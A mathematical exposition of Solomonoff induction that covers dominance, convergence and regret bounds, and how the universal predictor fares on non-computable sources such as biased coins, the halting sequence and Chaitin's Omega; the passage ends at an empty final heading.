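# Solomonoff induction when its assumptions fail: non-computable, incomplete and adversarial sources

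## What is Solomonoff induction, and what is it guaranteed to do when its assumption holds?

Solomonoff induction is a method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. It averages the predictions of every computable explanation of the data, giving shorter explanations more weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and Leonid Levin supplied a rigorous framework around 1970. In 1978 Solomonoff published the method's central theorem, which assumes that a computable probability measure produced the data. Under this assumption, the predictions converge to the true probabilities, and their total error is finite. No algorithm can carry out the method exactly, so it serves as an ideal with which to compare practical predictors.

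### Prediction with a mixture of hypotheses

A predictor that has received the bits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 must state a probability for each possible ninth bit. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that weather forecasting, classification and most other inductive problems can be translated into this kind of task.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, one that the bits alternate forever starting with 0, and the other that they come from a fair coin. Alternation starts with a weight of 1/4 and the coin with 3/4. Before any data, the probability that the first bit is 0 is 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/2), or 62.5%. Each bit that fits the alternating pattern leaves alternation's weight at 1/4 and halves the coin's, so after eight such bits the coin's weight is 3/1024. Alternation then has 98.8% of the total weight, and the predictor assigns a probability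 of 99.4% to the ninth bit being 0.

A probability measure μ assigns to every finite binary string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), because the bit after x must be 0 or 1. A fair coin, for example, gives every string of length n probability 2⁻ⁿ. The probability that the next bit after x is 1 is μ(1 | x) = μ(x1)/μ(x). A mixture is a weighted sum of hypotheses, ξ(x) = Σ w(ν)·ν(x), where w(ν) is the weight of hypothesis ν. It predicts by the same division, which is equivalent to updating each weight by Bayes's rule and averaging the hypotheses' predictions with the updated weights. The problem is called realizable if the true source is among the hypotheses with positive weight, and unrealizable otherwise.

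Solomonoff's idea was to include every computable hypothesis. This requires a list of them all and a rule for weighting them, both of which are less simple than they sound.

### Computability, and weight that goes missing

The theory uses three levels of effectiveness. A function is computable if a program can return its value to any requested accuracy. It is lower semicomputable if a program can print a rising series of approximations that converges to the value, with no bound on the current error. It is limit-computable if a program can print approximations that converge to the value but may rise and fall on the way, again with no bound on the current error.

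No program can list all the computable probability measures and nothing else. The reason is easiest to see with functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that always return an answer, and only those, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and always return an answer, but it would differ from every function on the list. This argument fails if the list includes functions that sometimes return nothing, since fₙ(n) + 1 may then have no value. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the framework of Solomonoff and Levin as applying the same solution to probabilities, which is to widen the class until a program can list it and accept some defective members.

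The defective members come from monotone machines. Such a machine reads input bits and writes output bits one at a time, and it cannot erase what it has written. When the input bits are fair coin flips, ν(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. If the machine keeps writing forever with probability 1, ν is a probability measure. But a machine might read one flip and print zeros forever if it is 0, or print a single 1 and then nothing more if it is 1. Then ν(1) = 1/2 but ν(10) = ν(11) = 0, so ν is not a probability measure, because the probabilities of 10 and 11 do not add up to the probability of 1.

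A function ν of this kind is called a semimeasure. It gives the empty string a weight of at most 1, and ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x) for every string x. If both conditions always hold with equality, ν is a probability measure. The difference ν(x) − ν(x0) − ν(x1) is called the semimeasure loss at x. Monotone machines produce exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. A program can list all the monotone machines, so it can also list these semimeasures, and the list includes every computable probability measure.

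The weights require a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs it on a fixed universal machine, which is a machine that can simulate every other. "Self-delimiting" means that no program is the beginning of another. This keeps the sum of 2^(−K) over all objects at or below 1, so these quantities can act as weights. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a program only has to specify n, the number of ones. K(n) is at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n plus a constant, which is about 29 bits plus the constant when n is a million. Most strings of a million bits have no description much shorter than themselves. For a semimeasure ν, K(ν) is the complexity of its position in the list. K is not computable, and a program can approximate it only from above, by finding shorter and shorter descriptions.

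### The universal semimeasure M

Solomonoff's predictor uses a semimeasure M that has two definitions. In the first, a universal monotone machine U runs on coin flips, and M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the minimal programs p that make U print a string beginning with x.

"Minimal" means that p no longer produces x without its last bit. This condition prevents double counting. A 100-bit program contributes 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the probability of generating it with 100 coin flips, and a program one bit longer contributes half as much.

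The second definition is a mixture over the whole list of lower semicomputable semimeasures:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x).

The first sum runs over deterministic programs and the second also includes probabilistic hypotheses, but the two agree up to a constant factor. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that this is because a probabilistic source is itself a mixture of deterministic ones. In an exact version, which Sterkenburg calls a representation theorem, varying the universal machine in the first sum yields the same set of functions as varying the computable weights in the second.

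M is lower semicomputable, because M(x) can be approximated from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length) whenever a new minimal program prints x. M therefore belongs to the class that it mixes. Its predictions are harder to approximate, because M(1 | x) is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and as the approximations to both numbers increase, their ratio can rise or fall. M(1 | x) is limit-computable, but Sterkenburg proves with a short diagonal argument that it is not lower semicomputable.

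The property that does the work in every theorem below is dominance. One semimeasure dominates another if it gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the weight that the other gives it. For M this follows from dropping all terms of the mixture except one:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), for every string x and every ν on the list.

Because some programs fall silent, M is a strict semimeasure, and its probabilities for the next bit sum to less than 1. Solomonoff's remedy was to rescale them at every step. If M passes 60% of a string's weight to its extension by 0 and 30% to its extension by 1, normalised M predicts 2/3 and 1/3. Formally, M_norm of the empty string is 1, and

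M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), where a is 0 or 1.

The divisor is never larger than M(x), so rescaling never lowers a conditional probability. Multiplying the conditional probabilities along the string gives M_norm(x) ≥ M(x), which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves by induction on the string's length. M_norm therefore dominates every semimeasure that M dominates, with the same constant. However, M_norm is only limit-computable, whereas M is lower semicomputable.

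### The theorem for a deterministic source

Suppose a 100-bit program on U prints the infinite sequence x₁x₂x₃…, and write hₜ for the history x₁…xₜ₋₁ before step t. The program alone contributes 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to M(x₁…xₙ), whatever n is. M(x₁…xₙ) is also the product of the conditional probabilities that M gave to the symbols one after another. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

Σ −ln M(xₜ | hₜ) = −ln M(x₁…xₙ) ≤ 100 ln 2 ≈ 69.3.

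The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the symbol that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the left side is the total log loss, and the bound is 100 bits. Since 1 − a ≤ −ln a for any number a between 0 and 1, setting a = M(xₜ | hₜ) and summing over t shows that the total error, Σ (1 − M(xₜ | hₜ)), is at most 100 ln 2 ≈ 69.3 over the entire infinite sequence. For a sequence of complexity K, the bound is K ln 2. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives this argument in a few lines.

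Since (1 − a)² ≤ −½ ln a, the squared errors sum to at most half the previous bound, or about 34.7 for the 100-bit program. Hutter (2003) derives this squared-error form in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

In the two-hypothesis mixture from the beginning, the total error comes close to such a bound. Alternation had weight 1/4, so the total error on an alternating sequence cannot exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. The actual errors (0.375 at the first bit, 0.3 at the second, 0.214 at the third, and so on) add up to about 1.19.

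We can also count wrong guesses if the predictor always guesses the symbol to which M gives the higher probability. Each wrong guess at least halves M's weight on the sequence so far, because the true symbol had probability at most 1/2. That weight never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so, as Leike observes, the predictor makes at most 100 wrong guesses, however long the sequence.

### The theorem for a probabilistic source

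When the source is random, we cannot expect M to give the next bit a probability near 1. The theorem instead bounds the distance between M's prediction and the true probability μ(1 | hₜ). The proof has four steps.

The first uses dominance. If μ is a computable probability measure, it is on the list, so M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x). Therefore log₂ (μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ) for every string x that μ can produce.

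The Kullback–Leibler divergence Dₙ is the average of log₂ (μ(x)/M(x)) over all strings x of length n, each weighted by its true probability μ(x). It is the standard measure of how much a predictor loses by using the wrong distribution. Since log₂ (μ(x)/M(x)) never exceeds K(μ), its average can't either, so Dₙ ≤ K(μ) bits for every n. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives the same bound in natural units, K(μ) ln 2.

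The total can be split into steps. Both μ(x) and M(x) are products of conditional probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum over steps. Let dₜ be the divergence between the two predictions for bit t alone, given the history. Each dₜ is at least zero, and their expected values add up to at most K(μ), however long the sequence runs, so most of them must be tiny.

Last, convert divergence into squared error. Let y be the true probability of a 1 and z the predicted one. Pinsker's inequality states that in natural units the divergence between them is at least 2(y − z)². To check it, fix y and subtract the right side from the left. The difference is zero at z = y, and its derivative in z is (z − y)(1/(z(1 − z)) − 4). Since z(1 − z) never exceeds 1/4, the second factor is never negative, so the difference falls until z reaches y and rises afterwards, and it never drops below zero.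 If M's two predictions sum to less than 1, the missing weight only makes the divergence larger. Putting the steps together:

Σ expected value of (M(1 | hₜ) − μ(1 | hₜ))² ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ).

This is Solomonoff's theorem of 1978. The random-program definition of M adds a constant that depends on the machine. Some papers give ln 2 instead of ½ ln 2 because they add the squared errors for both symbols. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) sums the errors over all symbols in this way for alphabets of any finite size.

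The proof uses the computability of the source only in its first step. The later steps, which are averaging, splitting and Pinsker's inequality, work for any probability measure μ. If μ is not computable, it is not on the list, its weight in the mixture is zero, and the constant 2^(−K(μ)) does not exist. The proof then gives no bound, but this does not show that M predicts badly. The argument also does not depend on the particular choice of weights. Any mixture that gives μ a positive weight w satisfies the same theorem with log₂ (1/w) in place of K(μ). Sterkenburg concludes from this that the predictor's provable reliability comes from dominance, not from a preference for simplicity. The argument does not need semimeasures either. Li and Teng mix only probability measures, although no program can produce their list.

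For a source with a 100-bit description, the total expected squared error is at most 34.7. Each prediction that misses the true probability of a 1 by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of such misses over an infinite future is below 3,466. Because the sum is finite, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with μ-probability 1. Totals far above the bound are also improbable. Hutter reports a sharper inequality for squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. For a 100-bit source, the probability that this distance's total exceeds 69.3 by 10 or more is at most e⁻⁵, or 0.7%.

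Because M dominates μ, a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that M's probabilities for all events in the infinite future, not just the next bit, converge uniformly to the true ones, again with μ-probability 1. So if a computable source never produces a non-black raven, M's probability that none will ever appear tends to 1.

Decisions based on M do well for the same reason. Suppose the 100-bit source is random and gives a 1 with probability 1/3 at every step. Someone who knows this always guesses 0 and errs about 333,000 times in a million guesses. Hutter bounds the expected number of additional errors by 2K ln 2 + 2√(E · K ln 2), where E is the informed guesser's expected number of errors. Here the bound is about 9,750, or 1% of all guesses. Leike improves it to K ln 2/ε for sources whose probabilities stay at least ε from 1/2, which gives 416 for ε = 1/6. Hutter's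 bound is much larger because it also covers sources with probabilities near 1/2, where a small error in the probability can change the guess. An excess like this over a stated competitor on the same data is called regret. For log loss, a version of the guarantee holds for every sequence, without assuming a source.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits the total error but doesn't determine when errors occur. For example, a source might print zeros up to position 10¹⁰⁰ and ones from then on. Its program is short because 10¹⁰⁰ is easy to describe, so its error bound is small. But by the time of the switch, M has long put nearly all its weight on zeros, so it fails to predict the change. Nobody could have told from the earlier data that an error was still to come.

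Even on a sequence of all ones, the rate at which M's predictions converge can't be stated in advance. A program that prints n ones and then a zero needs about K(n) bits, so M must assign a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)) to a zero after n ones. This probability rises whenever n is easy to describe. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that M gives a zero a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, although both probabilities are minute. Because there are arbitrarily large simple numbers, the error shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero, even though its sum is finite.

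The bound also cannot be computed in general, because K is non-computable. The length of any known program that prints the sequence gives a valid bound, but a shorter program may exist, and no general procedure finds the best bound. A forecaster who does not know the source has no program length to put into the formula.

The error bound also depends on the choice of universal machine. If machine V can simulate machine U with a 1,000-bit interpreter, a sequence with a 100-bit program on U has a program of at most 1,100 bits on V, and the bound on total error rises from 69 to 762. The invariance theorem guarantees that the shortest program lengths on two fixed universal machines differ by at most a constant that is the same for all sequences, so the choice does not matter asymptotically. But for any finite record of data, one can design a universal machine on which M confidently predicts that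 the next bit is 0, and another on which it predicts 1. Leike notes that the size of the constant rules out any finite-time guarantee that is independent of the machine, and Sterkenburg describes the choice as widely perceived to be a main challenge for the theory.

### Four ways for the assumption to fail

All of this assumes that a computable probability measure produced the data. The assumption can fail because the source is not computable. For example, a coin's probability of heads might be a number whose digits no program can print. The mixture does not contain the measure that describes this coin, although it contains measures for coins with computable biases arbitrarily close to that number.

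The source may also be able to stop after any symbol. It then corresponds to a semimeasure, which M dominates if the semimeasure is lower semicomputable. But the proof above averages over a true distribution whose next-symbol probabilities sum to 1, and for a source with semimeasure loss they can sum to less than 1. What M is guaranteed to do then depends on how much probability is lost and when.

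Other data is only partly structured. For example, every even-numbered bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can come from anywhere. A computable rule like this, which determines some symbols from earlier ones and leaves the rest free, is called a computable sub-pattern. A person would soon predict every even-numbered bit with confidence. But if the free bits follow no computable law, the whole sequence may have no computable source, and the theorem then does not guarantee successful prediction even for the bits that the rule determines.

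Lastly, the source may be an adversary who knows M and at each step produces the bit to which M assigns the lower probability. That probability is at most 1/2, so M's weight on the sequence at least halves with each bit and tends to zero. No program can print this sequence, because M would then make only finitely many wrong predictions on it, by the argument for deterministic sources.

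## Which sources break the assumption, and which of those does it predict well anyway?

Almost every source is non-computable. There are only countably many programs, so they can print the digits of only countably many numbers, and a coin bias drawn at random from the interval between 0 and 1 is non-computable with probability 1. An infinite sequence of fair coin flips is almost certain to be non-computable for the same reason. M predicts some non-computable sources nearly perfectly and others no better than guessing, depending on how fast the weight it gives the data falls relative to the probability under the true source.

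### Three degrees of agreement

Let μ be the true source. M merges strongly with μ if their probabilities for all future events converge uniformly, as they do for every computable μ. These events include ones that no finite number of observations can settle, such as "the long-run frequency of ones is 1/3". Next-step convergence requires only that M(1 | hₜ) − μ(1 | hₜ) tends to zero. Convergence on average is weaker still. It requires only that the average size of this difference over the first n steps tends to zero as n grows, so M can make large errors infinitely often if they become rare. All three kinds of convergence may fail on a set of sequences with μ-probability zero.

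Strong merging depends on the ratio M(x₁…xₙ)/μ(x₁…xₙ). Leike collects theorems showing that merging occurs if, with μ-probability 1, this ratio does not tend to zero. Conversely, for a predictor like M that gives every finite string positive weight, merging fails if the ratio tends to zero with positive μ-probability. A non-computable source can meet the condition for merging. Suppose the first flip of a coin has a non-computable bias and every later flip is fair. This source never gives a string more than twice the probability that a fair coin does. M dominates the fair coin, so it also dominates this source and merges strongly with it.

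When the ratio does tend to zero, the bound on the predictor's loss depends on how fast it shrinks. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, weaken dominance by letting the constant shrink with the length of the string. A predictor ρ dominates μ with coefficients cₙ if ρ(x) ≥ cₙ·μ(x) for every string x of length n. The log loss of ρ on x then exceeds that of a forecaster who knows μ by at most log₂(1/cₙ) bits.

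| Coefficients cₙ | Largest excess loss after n symbols | Guaranteed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Never below a fixed positive number | A constant | Strong merging |
| Shrinking like a power of 1/n | Order log n | Convergence on average, with probability 1 |
| Shrinking more slowly than any exponential | A vanishing fraction of n | The expected average error tends to zero |
| 2⁻ⁿ | n bits | None |

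The last row guarantees nothing because a predictor that always answers 1/2 satisfies it for every source.

The table has no row for next-step convergence. Ryabko and Hutter prove that coefficients that tend to zero never guarantee it, however slowly they shrink. For example, if the true sequence is all ones, a predictor could be certain of a one at every step except steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where it assigns a one probability 1/2. Over the first million steps, its total log loss is six bits and its average error is three millionths, but its error is 1/2 at infinitely many steps.

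### A coin with a non-computable bias

Suppose each flip of a coin lands 1 with probability θ, where θ is a non-computable number between 0 and 1. M does not merge strongly with this coin. To show this, Leike claims that M gives probability zero to the event that the frequency of ones tends to θ, which has true probability 1. The claim is true unless θ is limit-computable, meaning that a program can print approximations that converge to it. In that case, another program can use the approximations to print a sequence whose frequency of ones tends to θ, so M gives the event positive probability.

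A stricter event works for every non-computable θ. The event is that, from some point on, the frequency after n flips stays within n^(−1/3) of θ. The coin satisfies this with probability 1, and θ can be computed to any accuracy from a sequence that satisfies it. If a monotone machine running on fair coin flips printed such sequences with positive probability, we could fix its first few input flips to make success very likely, then compute θ by majority vote over the possible continuations. But θ is non-computable, so no such machine exists. M therefore gives the event probability zero after every history, although its true probability is 1.

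No other predictor could merge strongly with every coin either. The events "the frequency tends to θ" are mutually exclusive for different values of θ, and a probability measure can give positive probability to only countably many such events.

Predicting the next flip is much easier. After k ones in n flips, Laplace's rule predicts a 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), so four ones in ten flips give 5/12. The rule is a uniform mixture over all biases. As Rathmanner and Hutter explain, such a mixture is usually computable even though most of the sources in it are not. M therefore dominates Laplace's rule, and M's total loss exceeds the rule's by at most a constant.

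To bound the rule's own excess loss, note that it gives a string with k ones the probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. If we divide the coin's probability for the same string by this, we get

(n + 1) × (the probability of exactly k ones in n flips).

The second factor is at most 1, so the excess loss never exceeds log₂(n + 1), or about 20 bits in a million flips. It is usually about half that, because unless the coin is extremely lopsided, even the most likely value of k has a probability of order 1/√n. The ratio is then of order √n, and the excess loss is about ½ log₂ n. For a bias near 1/3, the expected excess after a million flips is about 9 bits. The loss grows at this rate because n flips determine θ only to an accuracy of about 1/√n, so only its first ½ log₂ n binary digits matter, which is 10 digits for a million flips.

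Suppose that Laplace's rule has a weight of 2^-100 in the mixture, so that M loses at most 100 bits more than the rule does. M's expected excess loss over a million flips is then at most 109 bits. The inequality behind Solomonoff's theorem limits its expected total squared error to 109 × ½ ln 2, or about 37.8. The expected number of predictions that miss θ by more than 0.1 is therefore below 3,780, and each doubling of the number of flips raises this bound by about 17. If the bias were computable, the bound would stop rising.

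### Does every next prediction converge?

For almost every coin bias, M's predictions converge to that bias with probability 1. Laplace's rule is a computable probability measure, and drawing a bias uniformly and then flipping a coin with that bias generates data from it. Solomonoff's theorem applies to this two-stage source, so M's predictions converge to those of Laplace's rule with probability 1. By the law of large numbers, the rule's predictions converge to the bias that was drawn. M's failure to converge to the bias therefore has probability zero in the two-stage experiment, which means it has probability zero for almost every individual bias.

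This argument does not establish that M's next-symbol predictions converge for every bias. It leaves out a set of biases with total length zero, and it does not identify them. Solomonoff's theorem covers the computable biases directly. But for a particular non-computable bias, such as one whose digits encode which programs halt, the argument does not show whether the predictions converge.

The mixture M contains Laplace's rule, but that alone does not guarantee that M's predictions converge too. Ryabko and Hutter show that a mixture can fail to converge even when one of its components does. Let the true sequence again be all ones, and let ρ predict a one at step n with probability n/(n + 1), which converges to 1. A second predictor, χ, gives a one probability 1 at every step except steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, where it gives a one the probability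 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. Mix the two equally. Just before step 65,536, χ has given the data a probability of 1/128 and ρ only 1/65,536, so χ has nearly all the weight, because it predicted better than ρ at almost every earlier step. At step 65,536, χ gives a one a probability of only 1/256, and the mixture gives it about 0.6%. The mixture's probability of a one tends to zero over later exceptional steps.

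Ryabko and Hutter conjecture that M converges at every step for every coin. They propose to prove this by averaging M's predictions over the second half of the history, which would smooth out isolated misses. If the mixture contained this averaged predictor, M should do no worse than it. But the averaged predictor uses M's conditional probabilities, which are only limit-computable, so it's not clear that the mixture contains it. The forum post *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* asks the same question about a coin with a non-computable bias. For this coin, Leike's thesis claims only convergence on average.

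A source is stationary if its statistical laws are the same at every position, even if each symbol depends on earlier ones. Ryabko and Hutter describe a computable predictor, published by Boris Ryabko in 1988, that combines versions of Laplace's rule for every length of memory. Its predictions converge on average for every stationary source, computable or not. M dominates this predictor, so M's expected average error on stationary sources also tends to zero. Ryabko also proved in 1988 that no predictor converges at every step for all stationary sources.

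### The halting sequence

In the halting sequence, the i-th bit is 1 if the i-th program in a list of all programs eventually halts, and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can compute this sequence. The sequence is deterministic, so a forecaster who knew it would have zero log loss, and all of M's log loss is excess.

That loss is still tiny. Suppose we know that exactly k of the first n programs halt. We can run all n in parallel until k of them have stopped. The others never will, so we can now write down all n bits. When n is a million, n and k take about 20 bits each, which suggests a loss of about 40 bits plus some overhead.

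We can cut this nearly in half because M(x) counts every program whose output begins with x, so a program may print more than the n bits we want. For n = 1,000,000, we round up to the next power of two, 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. The program needs the exponent 20, which takes about 9 bits, and the number of halting programs among the first 2²⁰, which takes 20 bits. M's total loss on the first million bits is therefore at most about 29 bits plus a constant. If the fixed part of the program takes 100 bits, M makes at most 129 wrong guesses about which of a million programs halt. This does not contradict Turing's theorem, because no program can compute M's predictions.

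This counting argument is known as Barzdins's lemma, after a 1968 result, and applies to every recursively enumerable set (one whose members a program can list). *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves the bound by the rounding method and also constructs a set for which describing the first n bits takes at least log n bits at every length n. The halting sequence for a suitable numbering of programs has this property, so its loss grows without limit. Rounding does save bits, since *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008) reports that for some recursively enumerable sets, a program that must print exactly n bits and then stop needs about 2 log n bits for infinitely many n.

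M can also do far better here than any computable predictor. According to *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, there is a recursively enumerable set whose first n bits have a description of length of order log n, but need one of length proportional to n if decoding must finish within any computable time limit. A computable predictor with a small loss would yield a short description that can be decoded within such a limit, so every computable predictor has a loss proportional to n on this set. M's loss is of order log n because M sets no time limit on the programs in its mixture.

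### Chaitin's halting probability

Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a universal machine running self-delimiting programs halts when fed fair coin flips. It equals the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that halt. A program can approximate Ω from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's contribution when it halts, but no program can determine when the first n binary digits have become final.

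The first n digits of Ω determine which programs of up to n bits halt. To find out which, we run all programs until the accumulated sum reaches the number those digits represent. No other program of n bits or fewer can halt after that, because it would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and push the sum above Ω. Twenty digits are therefore enough for a halting table covering about two million bit strings. The lecture notes show that Ω can in turn be computed from a complete table of halting programs, so the halting sequence and Ω contain the same information. The halting sequence spreads it so thinly, however, that a million bits hold only about 20 bits of it.

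The first n digits of Ω cannot be compressed by more than a constant number of bits. From these digits, we can find every output produced by a halting program of at most n bits, and then print the first string that is not among those outputs. That string has complexity above n. Since we can compute it from the n digits and a fixed set of instructions of some length c, the digits must have complexity above n − c.

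For sequences that resist compression in this sense, a theorem of Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr implies that M(x₁…xₙ) is at most a constant times 2⁻ⁿ. M therefore loses about one bit per digit on Ω, or about a million bits on the first million digits, and its predictions don't converge to the correct digits even on average. M loses at least as much on the sequence built against it. No computable predictor ρ does substantially better on Ω, since M's loss exceeds ρ's by at most K(ρ). A predictor with a 500-bit description can beat coin-flipping on Ω by at most 500 bits plus a constant, however many digits it sees.

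### What determines the loss

The halting sequence and Ω are both deterministic, non-computable and limit-computable, but over a million bits M loses about 30 bits plus a constant on the halting sequence and about a million bits on Ω. The losses differ because prefixes of the halting sequence compress much better than prefixes of Ω. M's loss on a string x is at most the length of any program whose output begins with x. Conversely, if M loses k bits on a string of length n, the string has a description of k bits plus terms of order log n.

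Intermediate cases are easy to construct. One is a sequence with recorded fair coin flips at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zeros everywhere else. Treated as a deterministic source, this sequence is almost certain to be non-computable. Its first million positions contain 20 flips, so M loses about 20 bits plus a constant, and its average error tends to zero. But its individual predictions do not all converge, because at the flip positions they tend to 1/2, whereas a forecaster who knows the sequence is certain. If the flips occupy every tenth position instead, M loses about 100,000 bits in a million positions, and its average error tends to 0.05.

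M's total loss on a deterministic infinite sequence is bounded exactly when the sequence is computable. A program that prints the whole sequence bounds the loss. Conversely, if the loss is bounded, a universal machine running on coin flips prints the whole sequence with positive probability, and the majority-vote argument turns this into a program for the sequence. For random sources, computability guarantees that M's expected excess loss is finite, but it isn't necessary. The loss is also finite for a source whose first flip has a non-computable bias and whose later flips are fair. Machines that may stop writing give rise to other non-computable measures that M dominates.

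## What can be guaranteed on every sequence, whatever produced it?

On every finite string, M's total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the predictor's complexity in bits. This bound needs no assumption about the source, so it holds for non-computable and adversarial data too.

### The regret bound

Take any string x and any computable probability measure ν, used as a predictor. By dominance, M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x). Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

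−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + K(ν).

The left side is M's total log loss on x, and −log₂ ν(x) is ν's loss, so M's regret against ν is at most K(ν). This bound holds for each string individually, so it doesn't assume a true source, whereas Solomonoff's theorem averages over the strings that a true source might produce. Sterkenburg proves the same result for any countable mixture, with the negative logarithm of the competitor's starting weight in place of K(ν).

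Suppose a competitor with a 50-bit description gives a 1 the probability 0.9 at every step. It loses 0.152 bits on each 1 and 3.32 bits on each 0. On a million bits with 900,000 ones, its total loss is about 468,996 bits, so M's is at most 469,046. On a billion bits with the same proportion of ones, the competitor loses about 469 million bits, and M still loses at most 50 more. The bound is weak for short strings. On 100 bits with 90 ones, the competitor loses 46.9 bits and M may lose up to 96.9, barely less than the 100 bits lost by a predictor that always gives probability 1/2.

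The bound doesn't depend on the order of the bits or where they came from. They might come from a coin, a stock market or a person who chose each one after reading M's prediction. If all 900,000 ones come first, the competitor's loss stays the same, but M's is far lower, because a short program prints 900,000 ones followed by zeros. The bound holds against every competitor at once, so M's loss is at most the smallest sum of K(ν) and ν's loss. A complicated competitor lowers the bound only if it predicts well enough to make up for its longer description. If it has a 5,000-bit description and loses 0.1 bits less per symbol than the 50-bit competitor, it gives the lower bound after 49,500 symbols.

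Some competitors switch methods, following one predictor up to symbol t and another from then on. Describing such a competitor takes the descriptions of both predictors, the number t and a constant number of extra bits. When t is about a million, describing it takes at most about 29 bits plus a constant, so M also competes with predictors that switch methods only a few times.

The theory of prediction with expert advice studies guarantees of this kind. A forecaster combines the predictions of a set of experts and tries to keep its regret against the best of them small on every sequence. With 1,000 experts, equal starting weights and log loss, a mixture's regret is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Ryabko (2016) notes in *Things Bayes can't do* that the typical method resembles Bayesian updating, because it lowers each expert's weight exponentially as the expert's loss accumulates. Under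 log loss the two can be identical, since 2^(−loss) is the probability that the expert gave to the data. Other loss functions require a separate analysis.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound compares M only with predictors in the mixture. The fair coin is one of them, so M never loses more than n bits plus a constant on n binary symbols. The bound does not imply that M's predictions converge to the true probabilities, because for a non-computable source all the predictors in the mixture may predict badly, as they do on Chaitin's Ω.

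The bound also does not determine when the excess loss occurs. An excess of 50 bits could come from 50 predictions in which M gives the actual symbol half the competitor's probability, or from a single prediction, a million steps into the data, in which M gives the symbol 2⁻⁵⁰ times the competitor's probability. If M has already lost 1,000 bits less than the competitor, a 50-bit bound allows M to lose 1,050 bits more than the competitor from then on.

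Sterkenburg points out that a mixture need not converge to the correct symbols even when some predictor in its pool does. A predictor can converge and still have an infinite total loss. For example, a predictor that gives the correct nth symbol the probability n/(n + 1) loses about 20 bits over the first million symbols, 30 over the first billion, and so on without limit. A mixture can have nearly the same total loss but concentrate it in rare, large errors. Ryabko and Hutter give an example of a mixture that fails to converge in this way, although one of its components converges.

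This failure cannot occur if the converging predictor is computable and the mixture is M. From some point on, the predictor always gives the correct next symbol the higher probability. A program can store the symbols before that point and then print the symbol the predictor makes more probable at each step. The sequence is therefore computable, so M converges on it by the theorem for deterministic sources.

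However, M's mixture also contains members whose predictions are not computable, including other universal semimeasures. Sterkenburg reports that for any two predictors based on universal semimeasures, there are sequences on which their predictions do not converge to each other. The two semimeasures dominate each other, so the predictors' total losses differ by at most a constant even on these sequences.

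### A non-computable device in the world

People on online forums have asked whether a human could outperform M in a world that contains a non-computable device. In their thought experiment, an orb displays the binary digits of Ω one after another. A human who works out what the orb is doing still cannot predict its next digit, because she cannot compute Ω. She and M both lose about one bit per digit.

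But the observer can use the displayed digits to predict other things. The first 20 digits determine which of about two million programs halt. Suppose the data consists of these digits followed by the two million answers. She gives each digit probability 1/2, then computes each answer and predicts it with certainty, so her total loss is 20 bits. Her method uses only past data, so a program can carry it out, and the mixture contains it. If the method has a 300-bit description, M's total loss is at most 320 bits.

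This example depends on M's mixture including semimeasures. If the orb displayed false digits, the contributions of the halting programs might never add up to the displayed number, and the observer's method would then stop making predictions. The method therefore corresponds to a semimeasure that isn't a probability measure.

The orb helps the human more than it helps M. Even without the orb, M would lose only about 30 bits plus a constant on the two million answers.

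Programs in the mixture can use the orb's digits even though none can generate them. A program can treat each new digit as a coin flip and still base other predictions on the digits already displayed. M therefore doesn't have to treat the orb's past usefulness as a coincidence, as one objection claims it must. If two orbs take turns displaying the same digits, for example, a short program can treat the first orb's digit as random and predict that the second will repeat it. M's loss is then about one bit per pair of digits, plus a constant.

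The argument covers only rivals who compute their predictions from the data that M receives. A rival with a private device that answers halting questions could compute each digit of Ω before the orb displays it, and after a million digits M's loss would exceed hers by about a million bits. The same problem arises if she can see the orb but its digits are missing from M's data. The argument also depends on human reasoning being computable, which is harder to defend in a world with non-computable devices, because a brain might use one.

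Even against a rival who only computes from shared data, the bound applies to the total loss on the device's outputs and everything else combined. If M predicts the outputs better than she does, the bound allows M to do correspondingly worse on the rest.

### Competing with an uncountable set

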